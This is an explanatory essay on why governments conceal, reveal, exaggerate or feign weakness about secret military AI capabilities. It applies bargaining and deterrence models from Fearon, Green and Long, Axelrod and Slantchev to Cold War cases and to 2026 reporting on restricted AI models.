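# Why states conceal, reveal or exaggerate secret AI capabilities

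## Secret AI programs, deterrence and the reasons to misstate strength

Governments keep parts of their military strength secret, and those parts can now include artificial intelligence (AI). A government might have a model more capable than any on the market, or use a well-known model in a way that no outsider suspects. Either way, it has to decide what it wants its rivals to believe about its capabilities.

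A state with a secret AI capability has four options. It can *conceal* the capability, so that rivals plan as if it did not exist. Concealment sometimes extends to feigned weakness, where the state encourages rivals to think its AI is worse than it is. It can *reveal* the capability, either fully or by selective disclosure, which means deliberately showing some facts while hiding others. For example, a government might demonstrate that its AI can break into a power grid without explaining how. It can *exaggerate* the capability, as Soviet leaders did with their missiles in the late 1950s. Or it can maintain *strategic ambiguity*, deliberately leaving others unsure whether the capability exists.

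A weapon cannot deter rivals who don't know it exists, but once it is revealed, they can study and counter it. How a government should weigh deterrence against secrecy depends largely on how much of the capability would remain effective after rivals discovered it.

### Deterrence, signals and cheap talk

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A state deters a neighbor's blockade, for example, if the neighbor's admirals expect to lose more ships than the blockade is worth. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes the requirements for deterrence from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War strategy. The deterring state must communicate its threat clearly and aim it at something the rival values. The rival must believe the threat, and must also believe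 that it will escape punishment if it holds back. A fully concealed capability does not meet the first requirement, because the state cannot clearly threaten to use it without revealing it.

A state may struggle to make its rivals believe what it says about its AI. It has private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or resolve that its rivals lack. For example, only the government that ran the tests knows how often its AI got into a defended network. Its description of the results may be cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true, such as a minister's boast that the country's AI is the best in the world. A costly signal is more credible because a weaker or less resolved state would find it too expensive or risky to imitate. The usual example is moving an army to the border, which costs money and which the government cannot easily call off without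 embarrassment.

Lonergan expects AI to be especially hard to signal with because even the engineers who build a model struggle to explain its outputs, companies keep their training data and methods private, and governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Lonergan offers these as propositions for others to test, based partly on experience with cyber weapons, and does not measure how rivals react to an AI demonstration.

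### Fearon's argument

The standard account of why states misstate their strength comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why two rational governments sometimes fail to reach a deal that would avoid war. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should be able to find a deal beforehand that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, but A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A on average, and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both sides better off than a war would. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the two sides' combined losses from fighting, *a* + *b*. The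 result assumes the states can divide the prize finely and their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it would rather let A have up to 0.7 than fight. A peaceful settlement would therefore give A between 0.5 and 0.7.

Now suppose that A owes its 60% chance of winning to a secret AI capability, and that B, unaware of it, puts A's chance at 30%. B thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it values war at 0.6 and will concede no more than 0.4. A will accept no less than 0.5. No settlement satisfies both, although the true odds and costs haven't changed. In general, if A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, a deal is possible only while *p* + *r* − 1 is smaller than *a* + *b*. With costs of 0.1 each, a deal remains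 possible as long as B underrates A's chance by less than 20 percentage points. Lower costs leave less room for error, so if each side expected to lose only 0.02, a mistake of four points would be enough to rule out a deal.

Fearon's central point is that although telling B the truth could help A avoid war, A also wants a good settlement, which gives it a reason to lie. If A could convince B that its chance of winning was 80%, B would concede up to 0.9 instead of 0.7. A state with no secret AI has the same reason to announce one. B knows this, so it discounts such announcements, including true ones.

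Fearon makes the point formally by letting one state issue a costless statement before the other decides how much to demand. If the statement affected the demand, a state would always say whatever brought the mildest demand, regardless of its strength, so the listener would learn nothing and the risk of war would not change. Costly signals are more informative, and Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they backed down. These signals can also raise the risk of war, since running that risk is often what makes them convincing.

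The crisis of July 1914 is an example of this discounting. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already dismissed such warnings three days earlier, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

States can also have an incentive to hide their strength, even when they would gain from showing it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Its government was willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe what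 Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. This is the historical case closest to a secret AI capability, and Fearon treats it cautiously, noting that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how concealed capabilities lead states to disagree about their strength.

States can also agree about strength and still fight, because one of them misjudges how much the other wants to avoid war. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 60%, but A thinks war is equally likely to do B 0.1 or 0.4 of harm. B would accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. If A demands just under 1, B accepts half the time, and the other half brings a war worth 0.5 to A. That averages about 0.75, so A takes the gamble. An AI system that secretly hardened B's networks against attack could create this uncertainty by making war less harmful to B than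 A could tell.

In a 1999 reply, *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On this view, Fearon's model can identify what makes war possible between rational states, but it cannot predict whether a given secret will lead to one. Fearon also described a separate cause, the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both ideas to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. The post reasons by analogy, since Fearon's evidence is a model and a handful of wars, all fought without AI.

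### Five kinds of classified AI capability

"Classified AI capability" can refer to at least five things, and what the state is hiding differs from one to the next.

The most familiar case is an *unreleased general model*, a system that a company or state has trained but not put on the market. Outsiders may know that it exists without knowing how good it is. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had released a model called Fable widely in June 2026. Fable is a limited version of the more advanced Mythos, which the company restricted to a small group because of fears about hacking. A state laboratory could also hide the model's existence.

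With a *military system built on a commercial model*, rivals may use the same underlying model, so the secret is what the armed forces have attached to it. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models, the most capable of their time, on classified US government networks. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to fast deployment, operational data and links to command systems. If Estes is right, public test scores are a poor guide to this kind of capability.

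A state might also hold a *secret research advance*, a method for making models better. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a public example. In autumn 2024, developers announced models that spent more time reasoning before they answered, and performance on many difficult problems jumped at once. A state that had found this method first and kept it secret would have had an advantage that was little more than an idea.

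The fourth possibility is a *stock of undisclosed software flaws found by AI*. An attacker can use such a flaw only until the software's owner repairs it, so the stock is a clandestine capability, one that loses much of its effect once the opponent knows how it works. There is some direct evidence about AI in this case. A US official told Finley that Mythos, in a test run with US intelligence agencies, had identified flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had given a Senate hearing a much stronger account, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this account to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, which declined to comment. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the test results. It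 is also unclear how exclusive the ability was. In the Associated Press's longer version of the story (2026), more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives call the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Finally, a state can have *hidden computing power*, meaning chips and data centers that its rivals have not counted. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model can do many tasks it fails at with little reasoning once it has enough computing power to think them through. A rival could therefore know exactly what the model is and still misjudge what its owner can do with it. The owner may misjudge this too, whereas in Fearon's account each government knows its own strength and only has to decide whether to be honest about it.

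The five can overlap. For example, an unreleased model running on hidden chips might find the software flaws, and a government could reveal the model, the chips or the flaws while hiding the other two.

### What was public in late 2026

By late 2026 it was public knowledge that leading American laboratories held stronger models than they released, and that the US government had early access to some of them. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and let the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.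 The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, disputes the word "voluntary" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It points out that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and Fable ten days after the order, and that OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an interruption in the government's access in June.

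The administration kept the details of the arrangement secret. In August it announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it bars companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

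All of this concerns access to models that companies built. The public does not know whether the United States, China or any other state has an AI program of its own that is ahead of the companies' best work, and a well-hidden program would look much the same from outside as no program. Nor does the public know what intelligence agencies have added to the commercial models they use, or whether they withhold any of the flaws those models find. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to get flaws repaired, but it does not settle whether agencies withhold some. One analyst, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, gave The Cipher Brief his judgment that China runs models that are not public, that outsiders have "limited visibility" into them, and that the gap with American models could be smaller or larger than it looks.

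## The trade-off between deterring with a secret capability and keeping it useful

Unlike most weapons, a clandestine capability may stop working once an enemy learns about it. A government that hides one therefore gives up its deterrent value, while a government that reveals one risks making it useless. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, illustrates the problem with reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch, using cyberattacks and electronic interference. If North Korean engineers found out which weaknesses these efforts exploited, they could repair those weaknesses and leave the Americans with little or no capability.

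### Hiding, claiming and demonstrating

The article's title refers to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks. The machine works, but it deters no one because the United States doesn't know it exists. Green and Long start their argument from this problem.

Something similar happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. US Navy ships used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans assumed that submarines of this type carried no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet military had secretly loaded B-59 with a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo. The captain said he would prepare it for launch, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it. Major John LaMonica recounts the episode in *Invisible Stop Signs* (2021),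 a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, and rates the torpedo's deterrent value as "none".

A government can instead tell the rival what it can do without revealing how. Green and Long expect the rival not to believe the claim, and Fearon would expect much the same. In Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general dismisses the Soviet doomsday machine as "an obvious commie trick" when he hears about it.

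A demonstration is harder to dismiss than a claim, but the rival's engineers can study it. If they find a countermeasure, the capability is useless in war and no longer deters anyone.

American policy has been to reveal some capabilities and conceal others. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." His statement does not specify which capabilities belong in each group.

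### Uniqueness and the rival's response

Green and Long propose two variables for making that choice. The first is how *unique* the capability is, which depends on whether its owner has another way to do the same job. The second is how easily the rival could *respond* with a countermeasure, which depends on engineering, cost and whether the rival's military bureaucracy would accept the change.

Roughly, a government should reveal a capability if the political gain is greater than the expected loss, which is the chance that the rival counters the capability multiplied by what the government would then lose. The table below applies this rule to invented numbers. The loss is 10 for a unique capability and 2 for a replaceable one. A rival counters the capability 80% of the time if it can respond easily and 20% of the time if it would struggle to.

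| | Rival can respond easily | Rival would struggle to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Unique capability** | Expected loss 8: conceal | Expected loss 2: reveal for a large political gain, and hide how it works |
| **Replaceable capability** | Expected loss 1.6: reveal if the gain is worth using up one of several | Expected loss 0.4: reveal |

Green and Long's 2017 article describes only the top left and bottom right cells. The other two follow from the same reasoning, and there the decision depends on how much the government stands to gain. If the political gain is 1, only the replaceable capability that is hard to counter is worth showing. If it is 3, everything is worth showing except the unique capability that is easy to counter. The two mixed cells have similar average losses, but a cautious government might treat them differently. Showing a unique capability that is hard to counter carries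 a small chance of a serious loss, whereas showing a replaceable one that is easy to counter makes a small loss nearly certain.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), the later and longer version of the argument, makes the matching prediction that states are more likely to signal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. Earlier scholars had mostly held that states have little reason to signal clandestine capabilities. James Holmes of the US Naval War College, reviewing the article in *Article Review 145* (2020), explains that losing a combat advantage can be disastrous in a crisis or a war, but that in a long peacetime rivalry states compete for the opinion of allies, voters and hostile leaders. Looking like the probable winner can then be worth losing some military advantage.

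### Four Cold War cases

The Soviet Union kept some of its nuclear missiles on submarines, where they were supposed to be safe from an American first strike. According to Green and Long, the US Navy was very good at tracking these submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. The pair's earlier article *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that most analysts have underrated how vulnerable such forces were.

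A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy then gave the secret away. Its material let the Soviet Union decipher secure Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. USNI News (2014) reports that Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, said Moscow also gained access to sensor data and to surface, submarine and airborne tactics. Green and Long write that the exposure proved the fears correct, and that the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track the submarines.

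This is the best evidence they offer, because nobody in Washington chose to reveal the capability. The Soviet Union learned the secret and then did what American leaders had expected. Still, the ring sold much more than facts about tracking, and Soviet submarines were changing their habits for other reasons. Holmes describes how longer-range missiles let the submarines stay close to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them, while better Western tracking gave them a reason to do so. A captain can retreat to home waters without knowing how the enemy hears the submarine, so a rival can sometimes respond to what a capability does without learning how it works.

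CANOPY WING, if it existed, belongs in the top left cell of the table. East German intelligence sources described it as an American electronic warfare program of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long call concealment the obvious choice, since the program could have been very valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. That argument depends on how long the secret will last, and they add that the Soviets may have fixed some of the weaknesses anyway in the mid-1980s. If they did so because spies had uncovered the program, the United States lost the capability without having used it to deter anyone.

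Concealment can also make a capability less effective. Holmes points out that people who never practice with a weapon under realistic conditions will probably use it badly, and that a completely secret weapon might not work. Green and Long describe a related problem inside the US government, which keeps its most sensitive projects in "special access programs" open to very few officials. In classified war games, many players learn only that some secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know only this much cannot plan properly around the capability.

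In the Flight 007 case, by contrast, the United States disclosed a capability. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean civilian airliner, and the Soviet government lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing intercepted Soviet air defense communications, which showed Moscow that the Americans could listen to them. Green and Long guess that Washington could accept this because the ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. They also suggest that the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption, and that their air defense force was slow-moving and powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. The United States gained a propaganda victory, so the case illustrates a disclosure that sacrificed little intelligence, but it does not show that disclosure deters.

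The United States used deception to try to avoid this trade-off with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. American officials allegedly used it to feed the Soviets false information tailored to what they were looking for. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth. Green and Long think the false material probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that stealth was real, but too little to help them defeat it. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of stealth had helped Moscow anticipate the threat and possibly focus its research, but found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

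Holmes thinks states can do this more generally. A navy might show that it can hit ships from a given distance but keep the technical details of its missiles and sensors secret. LaMonica reports that game-theoretic work by Vicki Bier, Nikhil Dighe and Jun Zhuang similarly found that partial secrecy can deter better than full disclosure or complete secrecy. Bier attributes this to the gaps in many defenses. An attacker who knows about a defense but not its gaps must either use the resources needed to overcome all of it or guess where the gaps are and risk defeat.

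The evidence that partially revealing stealth strengthened deterrence is weak. Green and Long say only that it "may have" done so, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth by 1988 simply because it was hard to do. Outward appearances can also mislead observers about who is stronger. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noticed that Soviet warships looked more impressive than the better American ones because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull.

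Besides prompting countermeasures, disclosure could lead a rival or a third country to build the same capability. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long. Diffusion matters most for capabilities that are hard to counter, which the two variables would otherwise favor revealing. Other states have good reason to copy a capability that nobody can defend against, and its first owner may then be vulnerable to it too.

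### Saving a surprise for high stakes

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had earlier treated secrecy as a problem of timing in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). The paper considers the owner of a resource such as a cracked code, a double agent or a new weapon, who usually can't use it to surprise an enemy without risking its exposure. The owner knows the current stakes but not when higher ones will arise. Axelrod proved that the best policy in this model is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use the resource. He illustrates this with a game in which a die sets the stakes and waiting costs money. On average, playing on every roll earns $7, waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3.

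Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, apply the model to software flaws. They define two probabilities. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that a flaw will still be usable next year if its owner does not use it now. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still be usable next year if its owner does use it. Let *q* be the probability that the stakes reach the owner's threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The flaw is then worth

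*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with *w* at 0.9, *P* at 0.8 and *S* at 0.4. Using the flaw every year it survives is worth 5.47, waiting for stakes of at least 3 is worth 5.77, and waiting for a 6 is worth only 2.94. Lower persistence favors early use. If *P* is 0.1 and *S* is 0.05, the owner should use the flaw at once, however low the stakes, because it will probably be gone next year anyway. Higher stealth also favors early use, since the owner can expect to use the flaw again. With *P* back at 0.8, raising *S* from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1.

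Rare but very important events make patience more valuable. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the other numbers match the first example, the formula's best threshold rises from the third level to the fourth.

Stealth is close to Green and Long's second variable, because a capability is less likely to be usable again if a rival can respond to it easily. Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing comes from economic coercion. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China halted its exports of rare earths, materials that electronics and car makers need. China supplied 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved this leverage for something more important. They also thought China could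 no longer use it. They were wrong, because a rival can take more than a decade to fix even a well-publicized weakness, and in 2025 Chinese rare-earth controls put heavy pressure on American manufacturers.

The model leaves out deterrence. Axelrod assumes that the owner's choice has no effect on the stakes, but a capability revealed in time might prevent the war its owner was saving it for. Axelrod also notes an exception to the case for waiting, which he credits to William Harris. If a secret is equally likely to leak in any year, whether or not anything important happens, it may leak during a long peace, before a major event arrives. The owner then has a reason to exploit it in peacetime, for example to influence what the other side spends on defense.

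### Revealing to provoke a response or calm a crisis

Thomas Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020) centers on influencing a rival's spending. Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner, treats a countermeasure as a cost to the rival as well as a threat to the state that revealed the capability. In his framework, rivals can follow a *standard program* from the start because it is public. A *classified program* delays their response by keeping them ignorant of it. A state uses *selective disclosure* to provoke a response that wastes rivals' money or sends their research in the wrong direction. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen and colleagues, 2024) says that as early as 1987, researchers at the RAND Corporation had proposed deliberately revealing capabilities to exploit Soviet fears of American technology.

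Mahnken says a government deciding what to reveal should consider how important the rival thinks the capability is, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival could counter it, how much effort that would take, and how soon the government could take the next step itself. A government with the next version nearly ready loses less if rivals catch up with the current one. Mahnken also suggests revealing some technologies that have no future, such as a "dead end" that tempts a rival into unproductive research. He would also hint at capabilities that may not exist, which is exaggeration and carries its own risks.

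Mahnken agrees with Green and Long about secrets that a rival could counter quickly and cheaply, which he calls "perishable". They differ more over capabilities that would be very expensive for a rival to counter. Green and Long consider what the owner might lose, while Mahnken also considers what the rival would have to spend. An article in War on the Rocks based on Mahnken's study says the United States succeeded with this approach when it unveiled the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. But Mahnken says that success is not guaranteed and that the subject needs more historical research.

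Jensen and colleagues, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ask when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. Their formal model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, in a long rivalry where each sees the other's gain as its own loss. Both want to avoid the losses of war, and neither is sure how strong the other is. The model also allows for disputes over things that the two sides think cannot be divided, such as the status of Taiwan. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a state has three reasons to reveal a secret capability.

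The first is to *substitute* for force. A much stronger state whose rival underrates it can show a new weapon instead of sending a fleet. This works only if the gap in power is large and the rival notices the demonstration and revises its estimate of the state's strength.

States can also reveal a capability to *reduce risk*. In this case, the two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling because its leaders think they are already losing. The other side reveals a capability to make the gamble look worse and to gain time for negotiation, so it needs good intelligence about what is driving its rival's leaders.

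Finally, a state can reveal a capability to compensate for setbacks in another war. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the coming years, because its performance in Ukraine has lowered NATO's estimate of its strength. They also argue that China has less need to reveal anything if it thinks recent wars have exposed American weakness.

Much of this assumes that the rival will see the demonstration and draw the intended conclusion. Jensen and colleagues know this is difficult and recommend supporting a demonstration with diplomacy and information campaigns. Fearon's argument suggests that revealing to compensate will be the least believable of the three, since a state whose army has just done badly has the most to gain from pretending to have a new weapon. The second reason is also hard to fit into a model of rational states, because it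 relies on one side misjudging the odds in a way the authors call irrational. Their report relies mainly on imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea to illustrate its conclusions, so it shows when revealing might make sense but not how often it has worked.

### Applying the two variables to AI

The table below applies Green and Long's variables to the five kinds of classified AI capability. Green and Long did not study AI models, and the table's entries are untested judgments.

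| Capability | How unique is it? | How easily could a rival respond? | What the variables suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased general model | Unique until another developer catches up | Hard to counter in general; the rival can strengthen its networks and speed up its own work | Show some results and hide the details, before the lead disappears |
| Military system built on a commercial model | The model is not unique, but the data and the links to weapons may be | Fairly easy if the rival learns which data or links to disrupt | Show performance in exercises and hide how the parts connect |
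| Secret research advance | Unique until someone else discovers it | Easy to copy once the rival knows the idea | Conceal the method and, if possible, its existence |
| Stock of undisclosed software flaws | Each flaw is replaceable if the stock is large and varied | Very easy, one flaw at a time | Conceal the important flaws; perhaps use up a minor one as proof |
| Hidden computing power | Rarely unique, since rivals have chips too | Slow and expensive to match | Reveal the amount, unless that would help a rival to attack the sites |

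A unique AI capability may not stay unique for long. Cybersecurity experts doubted that even Anthropic's Mythos models were unique in their ability to find flaws. If they were right, a government that hid a similar model for years would be protecting an advantage that others were about to gain. Mahnken's last criterion also favors disclosure, because a government with a better model almost ready loses little by showing the current one. Holmes's warning about practice is another reason not to hide a system completely, since an AI that has attacked only test networks may fail against a real one.

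Software flaws are the clearest example of a capability that its owner loses by showing it. An attacker exploits a flaw by sending the program an input that triggers a mistake in its code. If a government demonstrates this on a rival's network, the rival may have a record of the input and how the program responded. Its engineers can use that record to find the mistake, and the software's maker can then issue an update that fixes it on every computer that installs the update.

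A revealed flaw does not always become useless immediately. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that found about 30% of publicly released flaws were still unpatched after a month. But a government can lose the use of a flaw without demonstrating it. If it announces which program it can break into, the rival knows where to search, and an AI that is good at finding flaws could make that search much faster.

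AI also shortens the time a stock of software flaws stays useful, even if its owner reveals nothing. Axelrod and Iliev cite research from 2013 or earlier in which other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers over a three-year period, so a hidden flaw could be expected to last. They also argue that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the sooner someone else will find a given one, and the sooner its owner should use it. If many companies and governments search the same software with capable AI, hoarding flaws becomes less attractive. A state might then exploit its flaws earlier, over smaller disputes, or report them for repair while it can still get some credit.

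A secret research method is vulnerable in a different way, because news that it works can help a rival that has stolen none of the details. Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that fail, and abandon some good ones because they cannot tell which will work. Suppose an approach would cost a rival laboratory 10 to try and would be worth 30 if it worked. If the laboratory gives it a 20% chance, the expected return is 6 and the project is not worth starting. If news of a foreign success raises that estimate to 60%, the expected return is 18 and the laboratory goes ahead.

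Announcing a capability can help rivals reproduce it, even if the method stays secret. Reasoning models may be an example. OpenAI announced its first in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the timing does not prove that the announcement helped. But a government that wanted to deter rivals with such an advance would have to show them a jump in performance large enough to impress them, and their researchers would learn from it that there was something to find.

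## When strong states pretend to be weak and others stay ambiguous

A government can reveal a secret capability by how it bargains. If it suddenly demands much more than before, its rivals may guess that it has grown stronger. To protect the secret, it may have to demand no more than a weak state would, and settle for less than it could have won. Fearon's argument mainly explains why states want to look stronger than they are, while *Feigning Weakness* (2009), by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, works out when a strong state would rather look weak.

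### Looking strong in talks and weak in war

In Slantchev's model, states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A knows whether it is strong or weak, but B does not. A first demands a share. If B accepts, the dispute ends. If B refuses, it chooses whether to pay for more forces or fight with what it has, and then the two go to war. The winner takes everything, and both sides suffer losses from fighting.

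Fearon's model fixes each side's chance of winning before bargaining begins. In Slantchev's model, A's chance depends on whether B arms, which B decides partly in response to A's demand. Suppose arming costs B 0.10 and A's chances of winning are as follows.

| | B does not arm | B arms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak A** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Strong A** | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Arming costs B 0.10 and improves its chance by 0.05 if A is weak or 0.30 if A is strong, so it is worthwhile only against a strong A. If B thinks A is strong with probability *q*, arming improves B's chance by an average of 0.30*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.25*q*. This exceeds 0.10 when *q* is above 0.20, so B arms if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to be strong. In general, the threshold is (*k* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*), where *k* is the cost of arming, *b* is what B gains by arming against a weak A,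 and *s* is what it gains against a strong one.

If war comes, a strong A wants B's estimate to be below 20%, because being thought weak raises A's chance of victory from 40% to 70%.

While the two sides are still bargaining, a strong A wants B to believe it is strong, because B will then concede more. Suppose war costs each side 0.10. If B were sure A was weak, it would concede at most 0.40, which is A's 30% chance of winning plus B's cost of fighting. If B were sure A was strong, it would concede up to 0.60, which is A's 40% chance of winning even after B arms, plus B's costs of arming and fighting.

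### The feint

Slantchev shows that a strong A can handle this conflict by sometimes bargaining as if it were weak. With these numbers, a weak A always demands 0.48. A strong A sometimes demands 0.60, which reveals its strength, and sometimes 0.48, which Slantchev calls a feint. B always accepts 0.48, but it rejects 0.60 in 40% of cases and then arms.

This is an equilibrium because no state can gain by acting differently. A strong A gets 0.48 for certain from the modest demand. The high demand gives it a 60% chance of 0.60 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.30, which also averages 0.48, so it is willing to make either demand. A weak A would do worse in the war and average only 0.42 from the high demand, so it does not bluff.

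B's beliefs limit how often A can feint. Suppose B begins by thinking that strength and weakness are equally likely, and imagine 200 versions of A, half of them strong. If a quarter of the strong ones feint, 125 versions make the modest demand, and 25 of those are strong. That is exactly 20%, the most suspicion that B will tolerate before arming. The feint becomes rarer as B's initial suspicion grows. A strong A feints 58% of the time if B starts out thinking strength 30% likely, 25% of the time at even odds, and 6% of the time if B starts at 80%. (One sentence in Slantchev's article says the reverse, but the formula beside it is clear.)

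Feigning weakness can make war less likely. If A's demands always revealed its type, B would concede only 0.40 to a weak A, giving it more reason to bluff. B would then have to reject the high demand at least 44% of the time to discourage bluffing. When a strong A sometimes feigns weakness, it makes the high demand three-quarters of the time and B rejects 40% of those demands, so a strong A goes to war in 30% of cases. Slantchev uses this comparison to question the idea that democracies bargain better because open politics makes their threats believable, since a government that can't hide its resolve has to run the higher risk of war.

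The feint is harmless in this example because B always accepts the modest demand, so the surprise never happens. But if the two sides' combined losses from fighting are below 0.02, a strong A would rather fight even a prepared B than accept the modest share. It will then make the modest demand only if B might reject it and go to war unprepared, which makes the demand a way to lure B into a fight.

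Slantchev finds that A feints less often when surprise is more valuable, because B has more to fear from being caught unprepared. Suppose a strong A would beat an unprepared B 80% of the time instead of 70%. Surprise is now worth 0.40, and B arms once it sees a 14% chance that A is strong. At even initial odds, a strong A can feint only 17% of the time without prompting B to arm. A feints more often when arming is a heavier burden for B. If arming lowers B's payoff by 0.15 instead of 0.10, B's threshold rises to 40% and a strong A feints two-thirds of the time.

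Slantchev also checks whether the result depends on fixing B's response in advance. In a second version, both sides choose how hard to fight, and B fights harder the surer it is that A is strong. A strong A still gains from being underrated, but Slantchev could not construct a case where a strong A lures B into war.

### China's secret entry into Korea

Slantchev developed the model to explain a puzzle from the Korean War. By late September 1950, UN forces had routed the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or go on and unify Korea. China threatened to intervene, but it did so through its state media and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it said South Korean troops could cross the parallel as long as American troops did not. It had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilized its economy. American officials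 concluded that there was almost no risk that China would intervene.

In late November MacArthur's command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in North Korea, facing more than 440,000 on the UN side. China actually had over 300,000 there. They had come by winding mountain roads and hidden under camouflage during the day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. MacArthur launched what he called the "home by Christmas" offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

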